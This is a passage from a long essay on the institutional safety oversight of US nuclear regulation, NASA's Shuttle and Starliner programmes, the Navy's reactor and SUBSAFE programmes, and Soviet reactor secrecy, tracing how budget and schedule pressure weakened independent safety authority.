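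Semiscale had one cooling loop, while power reactors had two to four, which would give the water more routes to the core. The result therefore did not prove that real plants would fail. But the computer programs that engineers used to model emergency cooling had not predicted it, and regulators relied on the same kind of program when they approved plants.

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had worrying results too. They found that fuel cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit, or 35 minutes at 1,950, although reactor makers claimed it would survive below 2,700. It could also swell by more than 100 per cent, enough to block the flow of water, whereas industry tests had suggested a maximum of 60 per cent.

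Harold Price, who ran the regulatory staff, asked Hanauer to lead an urgent review. Hanauer learned that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho were about to lose their jobs, and that the Semiscale team had dismantled its model to build a better one and had no money to reassemble it. The AEC kept the test results from the public and, at first, from the Joint Committee. The Washington Post reported them on 26 May 1971. The AEC's chairman then asked the budget office to restore some of the research money and got $2 million. One of his senior managers thought the programme needed another $30 million or $40 million.

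On 19 June 1971, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC issued interim criteria for emergency cooling. Engineers had to show that cladding would stay below 2,300 degrees in an accident. They also had to assume that emergency water injected while the system was still losing pressure, a quarter to a third of the total, would be lost. To comply, a few plants would have to reduce their power, by 7 or 8 per cent in the case of Turkey Point in Florida. The research had changed the rules quickly, but only after the designs were fixed. Walker attributes the haste mainly to politics, because the AEC wanted to reassure its licensing boards and get ahead of a congressional hearing.

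### The hearings and Alvin Weinberg

The criteria did not end the dispute over emergency cooling. The Union of Concerned Scientists, of Cambridge, Massachusetts, published two critical reports, and in December 1971 the board considering a licence for the Indian Point 2 plant near New York said it did not have enough information to grant one. To avoid arguing the same issue separately for each plant, the AEC held a single national hearing, which opened in January 1972 and ran, with breaks, until July 1973.

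A coalition of 60 citizen groups took part, according to Time. Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties, was one of its leading figures. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) describes him as an unlikely person to trouble such a powerful agency. The most damaging evidence came from the AEC's own experts, whom Ford's side could question under oath. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge doubted that the criteria were strict enough and named more than two dozen other specialists who shared some of his concerns. Laboratory witnesses also described cuts to their research. Before the AEC issued the criteria, two members of its regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned that the computer programs were too uncertain to be a sound basis for licensing.

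Before the hearings, scientists had mostly raised these doubts in letters and memos to officials who wanted plants licensed. Some Idaho scientists were so afraid of reprisals that they met a reporter from *Science* at night on a back street and drove with him to a colleague's house. At the hearings, such people could speak with legal protection, and outsiders had the right to demand an answer.

Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, supported his staff. In February 1972 he wrote to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked against full-scale experiments. He lost his job around the end of that year. In his memoir, *The First Nuclear Era* (1994), Weinberg recalled Holifield telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg had also quarrelled with Washington over the molten-salt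 reactor he championed, which competed with Shaw's breeder for money. It is hard to tell which dispute did more to end his directorship, but the same officials had more power than he did in both.

In December 1973 the AEC announced its final criteria, which lowered the limit on cladding temperature to 2,200 degrees and set a 17 per cent limit on oxidation. Argonne's experiments later showed that the oxidation limit was too lenient for old fuel.

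### A research office for the regulators

By then the AEC had begun to separate safety research from promotion. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist who became chairman in 1973, created a Division of Reactor Safety Research and took the work away from Shaw, who then left the AEC. Because the change did not need a new law, a later chairman could have reversed it.

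Congress went further in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in January 1975 and had its own research office, with a director and a budget that reactor developers did not control. Promotion and weapons went to a new energy agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The Act also required the energy agency to do research for the NRC when the NRC asked and paid for it.

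Research funding then rose, partly because the new regulator was independent. High inflation and Congress's alarm after a serious accident also helped push the research office's budget to roughly $200 million a year in the early 1980s. By the late 1990s, it had fallen to less than half that.

LOFT ran its first pipe-break test with a nuclear core in December 1978, a decade late. The emergency water reached the core, and the fuel stayed far below the 2,200-degree limit. By then, utilities were running about 70 large reactors whose licences depended on emergency cooling working this way. In 1988 the NRC used LOFT and other experiments to let plants replace some of the deliberately pessimistic assumptions in their accident calculations with more realistic ones, and some plants could then justify running at higher power. Promoters of nuclear power therefore had a good commercial reason to want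 this research, but the benefit arrived years after Shaw's budgets, and his superiors were asking him about the breeder instead.

### The risk study and Three Mile Island

In 1972 the AEC also commissioned a new attempt at the calculation that the WASH-740 team had been unable to make. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed to work out the chance of a catastrophe from the failure rates of individual parts. His team drew fault trees, diagrams that show how smaller failures could combine to cause a large one. For example, if an emergency system has two pumps and each fails to start once in 100 attempts, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts if the failures are independent. If one power cable feeds both pumps and is dead once in 1,000 attempts, that shared fault is about ten times as likely to disable them as two separate failures. The team had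 to find such connections throughout a plant.

Hanauer liked the proposal but asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Critics attacked the draft as soon as it appeared. *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* (Gruss, 1974) reported that the Union and the Sierra Club thought the draft seriously underestimated the hazards. The final version, WASH-1400, came out in 1975 and put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year.

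Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed the study for the NRC. They praised the method but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. They could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, which compared the risk from reactors with that from meteorites.

The study found that small leaks, equipment faults and operator mistakes contributed more to the danger than a sudden break of the largest pipe, which had dominated the emergency cooling dispute. This was its most useful finding, but it received less attention than the headline number. On 28 March 1979, less than four months after LOFT's first nuclear test, failures of this kind caused an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. A light on the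 control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed. The emergency pumps started as designed, but a misleading instrument reading led the operators to think the system was too full, and they cut back the flow. About half of the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactivity escaped.

The researchers had spent more than a decade studying whether emergency water could reach the core, and far less time on whether operators would let it in. In September 1977 the same type of valve had already stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made a similar mistake before they stopped the leak. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer saw the danger, but clear instructions did not reach Three Mile Island. One accident is weak evidence about a probability, but US plants had run for only about 500 reactor-years by then.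 If Rasmussen's estimate had been right, the chance of a melted core in that time would have been about 2.5 per cent.

President Carter's commission on the accident found that the NRC had concentrated on large equipment failures and had paid too little attention to people. At a hearing in the U.S. Congress, one member called the commission's report a "striking indictment" of the industry and the regulator. The commission also saw traces of the old promotional outlook in the NRC, four years after the split. Many of the staff had come from the AEC. The NRC responded by setting up an office to study incidents at working plants. It closed the office in 1999, when it moved the work elsewhere in the agency.

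### The price of separation

Separation gave safety research a sponsor that needed the answers but had no laboratories of its own. The NRC still buys much of its research from the national laboratories, which get most of their money from the Department of Energy. A laboratory director who hopes to build the department's next reactor has some reason to avoid embarrassing it. But the NRC could hardly have built another LOFT itself, and researchers at the same laboratories had answered candidly in 1972 when asked the right questions.

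The NRC's research office was also meant mainly to check the safety of designs that others proposed, while the agency promoting nuclear power was responsible for inventing safer ones. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had asked since 1966 for research on plants that could withstand a melted core. The split risked leaving this work undone, because the NRC could not develop reactors and the promoting agency preferred breeders. Congress noticed the gap and in 1977 told the NRC to plan research on improved safety systems.

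An agency with no duty to promote an industry can still adopt the industry's point of view. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by a group that campaigns against government misconduct, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that operators had not made at 62 or more plants, some of them years after the NRC had declared the problem resolved. In 2001 the NRC's staff wanted to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor by the end of the year to inspect it for cracks. They let it run until February 2002, when workers found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the decision to delay. Plant owners also pay most of the NRC's budget through fees, which gives them a reason to lobby for a smaller research programme.

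Two scholars have examined whether splitting an agency is the right remedy. Eric Biber, in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), applied the multitask model to government and argued that agencies neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with their main task. He warned that a split can turn this conflict into a dispute between agencies, and he considered alternatives such as giving another agency the right to comment or veto. Christopher Carrigan, in *Structured to Fail?* (2017), found that US regulators with other duties performed worse on average than those that only regulated. But his study of the agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill led him to doubt that its combined duties had caused the disaster. He also stressed that separate agencies can lose the benefits of coordination.

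The AEC's history fits Biber's argument well. The commissioners could count licences and watch the breeder's progress, but they could not see the value of an experiment until it went wrong. The history also supports part of Carrigan's argument, because Congress and the Bureau of the Budget pushed in the same direction as the AEC's own mandate. A separate regulator in 1965 would still have faced the Joint Committee and the Bureau, but it would have had no reason of its own to hide Brookhaven's figures, and it could have chosen LOFT over the breeder with whatever money it had.

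### The line blurs again

The US government has recently moved the promotion and regulation of nuclear energy closer together. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to send their important rules to the White House for review. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, without citing any of the legal grounds for removal, such as neglect of duty.

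The largest changes came in executive orders of 23 May 2025. One, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and directed it to rewrite its rules, reconsider how it estimates harm from low doses of radiation, and cut staff. It also directed the NRC to reduce the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that first pressed the question of melted cores, to the minimum the law requires. According to the order, the NRC has tried to protect people from remote risks while ignoring the consequences of having too little nuclear power. This criticism has some merit. Nobody blames a nuclear regulator for deaths from coal smoke, which occur every year, but delaying a nuclear plant may keep a coal plant running.

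A second order directed the Department of Energy, which has long authorised its own reactors without an NRC licence, to extend that power to a pilot programme for privately built test reactors outside the national laboratories. It set a goal of having at least three running by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects from ten companies, which pay their own costs. The department promotes the technology and has a public deadline to meet, and it also decides whether these reactors are safe enough to start.

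Most of the designs are much smaller than the plants of the 1970s and contain less radioactive material, so an accident would probably do less damage. The department's laboratories also have decades of experience with test reactors, but the AEC had that experience too, and LOFT still ran ten years late. The department's decisions will matter beyond the pilot, because the order on the NRC also calls for a faster route to a commercial licence for designs that the Department of Energy or the military has already tested.

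## Who can overrule the schedule: NASA and the US Navy's reactor programme

Congress could take reactor safety away from the AEC because a new agency could license the plants. No outside regulator licenses NASA's own crewed spacecraft or the US Navy's reactors. The people who check these spacecraft and reactors work for the same organisation as the people who must meet the schedule, so the outcome of a dispute between them depends on internal rules.

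A safety body in that position needs four powers. Suppose a rocket's seals must hold in hot gas, and inspectors find one scorched after a flight. A body that sets requirements can insist that no gas may touch the seals. If it alone can grant waivers, the programme manager cannot fly again by deciding that a little scorching is acceptable. If it can commission tests, it need not rely on the manager's estimate of how much scorching a seal can survive. If it can stop an operation, it can keep the rocket on the ground until someone has settled the question. Some authors also propose this last power for a government AGI project. The powers depend on each other, because officials who can stop a launch but cannot order a test will seldom have the evidence to justify stopping it.

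A budget confers none of these powers, but it matters who provides it. A manager who pays for ten safety engineers this year can pay for eight next year. Even if he never threatens them, engineers who expect him to influence their next promotion may raise fewer objections. An independent technical authority avoids this because the programme manager controls neither its funding nor its members' careers. It sets technical requirements, and only it can waive them. NASA had no such authority when it lost two Space Shuttles.

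### Apollo 1 and the advisory panel

On 27 January 1967 three astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, were rehearsing a countdown in an Apollo capsule on the launch pad. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, and many ordinary materials burn fiercely in those conditions. A fire broke out, probably because of faulty wiring, and the rising pressure held the inward-opening hatch shut. All three men died. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket had no fuel in it.

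NASA's headquarters briefly had an office for reliability and quality, funded by the crewed spaceflight programme, but it had disappeared from the organisation charts by 1963, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). After the Apollo 1 fire in 1967, Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices, but these were still funded by the programmes they checked.

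Congress also created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. It had at most nine members, up to four of them from NASA, and NASA employees served as its staff. The law required it to review the studies and plans that NASA referred to it and to advise the head of NASA about hazards. It could not refuse a waiver, order a test or stop a launch.

### The booster joint

The Space Shuttle first flew in 1981. Two large solid-fuel boosters helped lift it. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, made them in segments that workers in Florida stacked. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a back-up to the first. At ignition the pressure made the steel walls bulge and the joint open slightly, so the rings had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second.

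On 28 January 1986, on the Shuttle's 25th flight, hot gas burned through a joint and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman. After many hours of testimony, its members noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

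The commission found that damage to the rings had become more frequent. Inspectors found only one damaged ring in these joints over the first nine flights, but they found damage after more than half of the flights from the tenth on. One likely cause was the leak test, a safety check in which workers pumped gas between each joint's two rings. They had doubled the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch because the protective putty could hold back gas at lower pressures and hide a bad seal. The higher pressure sometimes blew holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a direct path to the rings at ignition. In the summer of 1985, project officials told Jesse Moore, NASA's head of spaceflight, that raising the test pressure was the remedy.

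Wiley Bunn ran quality assurance at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. He later said that his staff had the data but nobody had assembled it. They had too few people to do so. Marshall's safety and quality staff shrank while flights became more frequent, because NASA had declared the Shuttle operational in 1982 and expected routine flights to need less checking. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25 per cent of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10 per cent.

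NASA decided in 1982 that the back-up ring might not work, and put the joint in its most serious category, for parts that have no back-up and whose failure could kill the crew. Most problem reports at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as having a back-up. In 1983 the programme also stopped requiring Marshall to report most safety problems to the Shuttle's managers in Houston. The safety director at the Johnson Space Center in Houston had proposed this change to cut paperwork that he thought was unproductive.

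NASA had a procedure for stopping flights. After a launch in April 1985, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring in one booster's nozzle by 0.171 inches, although they had predicted at most 0.070 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a "launch constraint", a formal reason not to fly, on the next six flights, then waived it for each one. Marshall should have told the managers above it about the constraint but did not. The constraint stopped none of the six flights because the official who could waive it also had a schedule to keep.

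On a conference call the evening before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying because cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged them, and Thiokol's executives withdrew the advice. No safety official took part in the call. All four earlier launches with joint temperatures below 65 degrees Fahrenheit had damaged the O-rings, compared with three of about twenty warmer launches. The engineers had left the undamaged flights off their charts, which hid this pattern.

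### How engineers came to accept the damage

According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the commission concluded that managers had come to accept the problem as "unavoidable and an acceptable flight risk". In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that this happened while managers and engineers were mostly following NASA's rules. Each time they found damage, they measured it, looked for a cause and ran tests. The tests indicated that a ring could still seal with even more damage, so they recorded the risk as acceptable. After the next flight they compared any new damage with what they had already accepted, so slightly worse damage looked like a small change. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

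Safe landings were weak evidence that each decision was right, although they seemed to confirm it. If a fault destroys one flight in 25 on average, a programme still has a 38 per cent chance of completing 24 flights in a row.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, objected that Vaughan had attributed to culture what was really an exercise of power. His objection fits the evening before the launch well, because the engineers saw the danger and the managers overruled them. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in writing six months earlier that people could die. Vaughan's account fits the preceding years better, because the engineers who later objected had helped to justify flights with known damage.

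The two explanations suggest different remedies. If managers overrode good advice, a veto for the advisers would have saved the crew. But if everyone's standards had slipped, safety officials who sat through the same meetings might never have used a veto. NASA would then have needed a fixed requirement, and someone who had not taken part in the earlier decisions to judge each waiver request.

### Columbia and the missing pictures

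After Challenger, NASA set up a new safety office at headquarters under George Rodney, who reported directly to the administrator. The Rogers Commission had wanted the office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but it set policy instead, and safety staff at the space centres still depended on the programmes for money. GAO told NASA in 1990 that this arrangement was not independent, and review teams made similar complaints in 1999 and 2002. The 2002 team suggested that each launch should require three "keys", one of them held by an independent safety group. Warwick reported for the aviation publisher FlightGlobal that the Shuttle's budget and workforce had shrunk by 40 per cent in the 1990s.

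On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Shuttle's original specification did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the spacecraft. Foam still came off on most flights, and managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance job. Three months before Columbia's launch, foam from the same part of another tank had dented a booster, but managers cleared the next flight. During Columbia's mission, the chair of the mission management team looked up the reasoning behind that decision and called it "lousy" in an email.

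Engineers assessing the damage wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Without pictures, they had to rely on a computer model, Crater, and the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris the model was designed for. The analysts running it were new to the job and working without their more experienced colleagues for the first time. Managers refused to request pictures because the engineers had not shown that they were necessary. As the Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out, the engineers could not prove the danger without the pictures. The engineers' findings had taken 40 minutes to present to a lower-level group but were covered in three minutes at the mission managers' meeting, where the safety staff were largely silent.

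Columbia broke up on 1 February as it returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. The board later had foam fired at a wing panel, and the impact made a hole about 16 inches across. NASA's safety staff had lacked the authority to order that test. NASA managers told the board that nothing could have saved the crew. A study for the board found that a rescue by another Shuttle, already being prepared for launch, would have been risky but possible if NASA had learned of the damage early enough.

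The Shuttle's programme manager was responsible for its safety and had a safety staff of one. An official at the Johnson Space Center advised the programme on safety and also ran headquarters' pre-launch safety review, so he was partly checking his own work. NASA had listed 4,222 critical items whose failure could destroy the Shuttle and kill its crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, about three-quarters, and had not reviewed more than a third of those waivers in ten years.

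### What NASA built

The board recommended an independent technical authority for the Shuttle. It would set technical standards, be the only body that could waive them, analyse hazards across the whole vehicle and verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Warwick reported that Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. This mattered because managers had not classed the earlier foam strike as one, and so they could fly again without explaining it.

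In 2003 NASA created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose specialists carry out independent tests and analyses for any of the agency's programmes. The centre could investigate, but it had no power to refuse a waiver. Admiral Harold Gehman, who had chaired the board, testified that the centre did not meet the recommendation by itself (House Science Committee, 2003). SpaceNews reported that he also told the committee NASA should not rely on senior managers to step in once "cost and schedule pressures have resumed".

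In 2005 NASA gave technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon moved much of it to senior engineers at the space centres, alongside separate authorities for safety and for astronauts' health. These officials do not work for the programme manager, who needs their agreement before accepting a serious risk. If they disagree, the dispute goes up through the agency, and the final decision can fall to the administrator, who is also responsible for the schedule.

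Griffin had to make such a decision in June 2006. The external tank had shed a large piece of foam on the first flight after the Columbia accident, and engineers had not yet redesigned another part of the tank where foam might come loose. The chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed launching. Griffin overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the Shuttle was damaged, and that waiting would force later flights into too tight a schedule. The Shuttle returned safely, though that alone is weak evidence that he was right. Unlike in 1986, the objections had reached the head of the agency, and he accepted the risk publicly.

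### Starliner and Artemis

NASA now buys many crewed flights from companies, so its engineers often have to judge spacecraft that others designed. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station, and several of its thrusters failed on the way. The capsule was due to stay in orbit for 8 to 14 days but stayed for 93, NASA reports. Boeing believed the capsule could bring the astronauts home safely. NASA disagreed and was willing to disrupt the schedule and embarrass a contractor to protect the crew. It brought the capsule back empty, and the two astronauts returned in March 2025 in a SpaceX capsule.

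NASA's earlier decision to launch Starliner looks worse. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) says that an independent team NASA appointed in February 2025 blamed the agency's leadership and culture as well as the hardware, in findings NASA published a year later. Jared Isaacman, the administrator, said that Boeing had built Starliner but that NASA had "accepted it and launched two astronauts to space", as quoted in Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*. Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'* (2026) reports that the investigators also described unprofessional conduct during the mission.

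NASA put the flight in its most serious category of mishap, along with Challenger and Columbia. Nobody was hurt, but the category covers very costly failures as well as deaths. NASA did not classify the flight until twenty months after the launch, even though the Columbia board had wanted independent engineers to decide what counts as an anomaly.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel still exists, although all its members resigned in 2003 after criticism of its performance. Congress strengthened its position in 2005, and the panel's *ASAP Annual Report for 2024* (2025) explains that it must now report every year to Congress as well as to the administrator. According to NASA, the panel's next report listed technical authority as one of several connected problems, along with staffing, budgets and the way the agency buys spacecraft. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in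 low Earth orbit* adds that budget cuts will leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960, and that service contracts blur who is accountable for safety. An official may therefore have the authority to refuse a waiver but lack the engineers to judge whether a company's request is reasonable.

The panel also continues to depend on persuasion. In its report for 2023, it worried about how many things NASA planned to do for the first time on its first Artemis Moon landing. In December 2025, it was still asking the agency to reconsider the plan, according to ISS Tracker's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*.

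NASA also made a decision in the Artemis programme that resembles the one about the O-rings. In 2022 the heat shield of an uncrewed Orion capsule lost charred material in more than 100 places during its return from the Moon. NASA spent two years on the problem and traced it to gas trapped in the shield. It decided to keep the shield on the next capsule, which would carry a crew, and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere. This time engineers reproduced the damage in tests, and outside reviewers examined their explanation. A safe return would not settle whether the decision was sound, since the Shuttle returned safely many times with damaged O-rings.

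### Naval Reactors

The Columbia board wanted NASA to learn from two US Navy programmes, one of which was Naval Reactors. Admiral Hyman Rickover developed nuclear propulsion for ships there from 1948 and stayed in charge for almost 34 years. Naval Reactors is responsible for its reactors from design to disposal, including research, crew training and safety. By law its director now holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy and serves for eight years. That is far longer than most senior officers stay in one job, so the director will probably still be there when the results of his decisions appear.

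*Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*, given to Congress in 2003, describes how Bowman ran the Navy's reactor programme. He had a headquarters staff of about 380, and around 50 people reported directly to him. His section heads averaged more than 25 years in the programme. When a problem arose, the staff first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable, and only then which of those fitted the budget and schedule. If none did, they asked for more money or time. When they disagreed, both sides presented the facts to Bowman.

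When Bowman spoke, the Navy's nuclear ships had travelled more than 128 million miles without a reactor accident. He did not credit this record to an independent safety department. He said safety was everyone's job and should not belong to a separate group that tried to impose it on the rest. He did keep a small section of full-time safety analysts, partly to check that his engineers were not getting used to threats.

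### Thresher and SUBSAFE

The Navy set up SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme, after the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), then in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements, described the likely sequence in his testimony, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint probably failed and let water into the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the pipes.

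Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints. At its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. About 14 per cent were substandard. At that rate, the whole submarine would have had more than 400 bad joints. Like NASA with the O-rings, the Navy had evidence of the hazard before the accident, and the schedule limited how far anyone pursued it.

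Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme meant only to keep water out of submarines and to make sure that a flooded one can reach the surface. It doesn't cover fires, weapons or reactors. Engineers must design, build, test and repair every part that matters for this purpose to SUBSAFE's requirements, and workers must document what they did. The Navy will not certify a submarine without these records, however good the work was.

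Three separate groups take part in certifying a submarine. The technical authority sets the requirements and decides on waivers. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule and must show that the submarine complies. A safety and quality office audits shipyards, contractors and the Navy's own headquarters. Any of the three can stop the process until its concern is resolved. The technical authority has no delivery date to meet, which is one remedy for the multitask problem.

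SUBSAFE has had lapses. The Navy set up the independent safety and quality office only in 1985. Its audits found discrepancies, and a review by senior experts then found that people had become complacent and had begun to treat SUBSAFE's standards as goals. The system relies on documents, which makes it vulnerable to convincing false ones, and later audits missed a serious fraud. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington State admitted to about three decades of falsifying strength tests on steel for submarine hulls.

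The overall record is nevertheless impressive. From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003. It lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, and has lost none since. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and nobody has fully explained its sinking. SUBSAFE may not account for all of the improvement, since the earlier average includes much more primitive submarines. But even if the underlying rate had already halved by 1963, the Navy would have expected to lose six or seven.

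### Is the Navy a fair model for NASA?

The board chose these programmes because engineers who were not responsible for cost or schedule controlled the technical requirements in them. Familiarity may also have influenced the choice. NASA and the Navy had begun comparing their safety practices in August 2002, before the accident. Gehman was a retired admiral, and the Naval Reactors Historical Association lists five people from the Navy's nuclear programme on the board's support staff. A board with different experience might have studied different organisations, though that does not make this board wrong.

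The board also picked organisations that had succeeded and looked for what they had in common. Other organisations may have had equally independent engineers and failed, and the board would not have found them this way. Its third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company that checks whether Air Force rockets are ready to launch. The board reported that 2.9 per cent of launches with these checks failed, compared with 14.6 per cent of commercial launches. But the figures came from a briefing at a forum held by the company, and the two groups of launches may have used different rockets. A fairer study would choose organisations by how they assign authority, without looking at their accident records first.

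The technologies differ too. The Navy operates many similar reactors and improves them gradually, whereas Columbia's last flight was only the 113th of the Shuttle programme. A new submarine can make shallow dives before deep ones, but a Shuttle could not fly partway to orbit to test its joints. Navy-style rules can even hinder research, as they did when Milton Shaw applied them to the LOFT reactor.

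This is a good reason not to copy every rule, but it excuses little of what happened to the two Shuttles. Engineers already had a specification that prohibited dangerous debris, and they had inspected damaged O-rings for years. A programme can enforce a requirement after it has been broken even if the technology is immature, but it needs someone who can refuse to fly and whose superiors will accept the delay.

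The board also described SUBSAFE as relatively immune to budget pressure, while NASA had cut the Shuttle's workforce to save money. But Sullivan told Congress in the same year that staff cuts made him doubt whether the Navy could keep supervising submarine work properly, so the contrast was less sharp than it looked. Still, the Navy has a large and lasting need for submarines, and a fleet commander can often send another boat if one stays in port. NASA had only a few Shuttles and was under pressure to finish the space station on time.

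Naval Reactors also complicates the case against the AEC's dual mandate, because it too develops reactors and judges their safety. One difference is that Rickover and his successors didn't need to sell reactors to anyone and could not blame a utility or a regulator for an accident. A long-serving director with this much power can be an excellent safeguard if he is careful, but few people can correct him when he is mistaken.

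### Two theories of accidents

The Columbia board also consulted two theories about whether better organisation can prevent accidents at all. Perrow had set out the more pessimistic one in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying Three Mile Island. He argued that small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident in systems whose parts can affect each other in unforeseen ways and in which one failure quickly leads to the next. Such systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise when something unforeseen happens, but they also need strict central control because failures spread quickly, and no organisation can fully provide both. Extra safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complicated.

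Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley were more hopeful. In the 1980s they studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and their findings became known as high-reliability theory. These organisations trained constantly, rewarded people for reporting mistakes and could change how they made decisions. Aircraft carriers offer a partial answer to Perrow's dilemma about central control, because they have a strict hierarchy but a junior sailor who sees something wrong on the flight deck can stop a landing.

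The Shuttle accidents support the hopeful theory in one respect. Both began with a problem that engineers had seen many times and could have investigated further, not with an unforeseeable combination of faults. Perrow himself did not regard Challenger as a normal accident in his sense. But his warning about extra safety devices applies. The back-up O-ring reassured managers who did not realise that the movement of the joint could disable both rings at once. Extra safety staff can give the same false reassurance. NASA had safety staff at headquarters, in the space centres and in the programme, and each group could assume that another was checking the foam.

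Long safe records cannot easily settle the argument. By 2003 the Navy's reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. By the calculation that the AEC's consultants made in the 1960s, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of an accident is below about one in 1,800 per reactor-year. Perrow's supporters can say that the Navy has not run its reactors for long enough. Supporters of high-reliability theory can also explain away any accident by saying that the organisation was not reliable after all.

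The choice of theory affects how much to expect from an independent technical authority. If good organisation can prevent most accidents, a strong authority may make a hazardous programme acceptable. If some technologies will eventually fail however carefully people run them, the remedy is to redesign them or give them up, as Perrow wanted to do with nuclear power. SUBSAFE's officials can keep a submarine in port, but only the political sponsor can decide that the Navy should stop building submarines.

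## Secrecy and outside review: Soviet reactors and US nuclear weapons

An official can refuse a waiver because of a hazard only if she knows about it. Safety research protects people when its results reach someone who can act on them, such as an operator who can avoid a risky manoeuvre, an engineer who can change the design or a minister who can fund the change. If these people do nothing, someone else has to find out about the hazard and complain.

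Secrecy makes design flaws harder to find because fewer people can look for them. Suppose that each competent reader has a 5 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw. Ten readers with security clearances would then have a 40 per cent chance of finding it, while a hundred readers would have a chance of more than 99 per cent. These figures assume that readers think independently, but engineers who trained at the same institute may all miss the same thing. Secrecy rules can also stop staff from warning people about a hazard that threatens them. Outsiders cannot ask about a hazard they don't know exists, so the programme is left to judge itself. A government may have good reasons to classify a design, but classification can also hide misconduct, as it did when the AEC concealed the Manhattan Project's plutonium injections.

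### Warnings about the RBMK

The Soviet Union built RBMK power reactors at Leningrad, Chernobyl and several other sites. In these reactors, graphite keeps the chain reaction going and the cooling water absorbs some of the neutrons. When the water turns to steam, more neutrons remain to split uranium, so the reaction can speed up. The designers calculated that losing all the water would eventually stop the reaction, but calculations from 1980 onwards showed that it would make the reaction accelerate out of control.

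The fullest public account is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), often called INSAG-7 after the agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which wrote it. INSAG-7 reprints a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, who had worked as an engineer at Chernobyl and may have sympathised with its staff. But the advisory group shared many of the commission's concerns.

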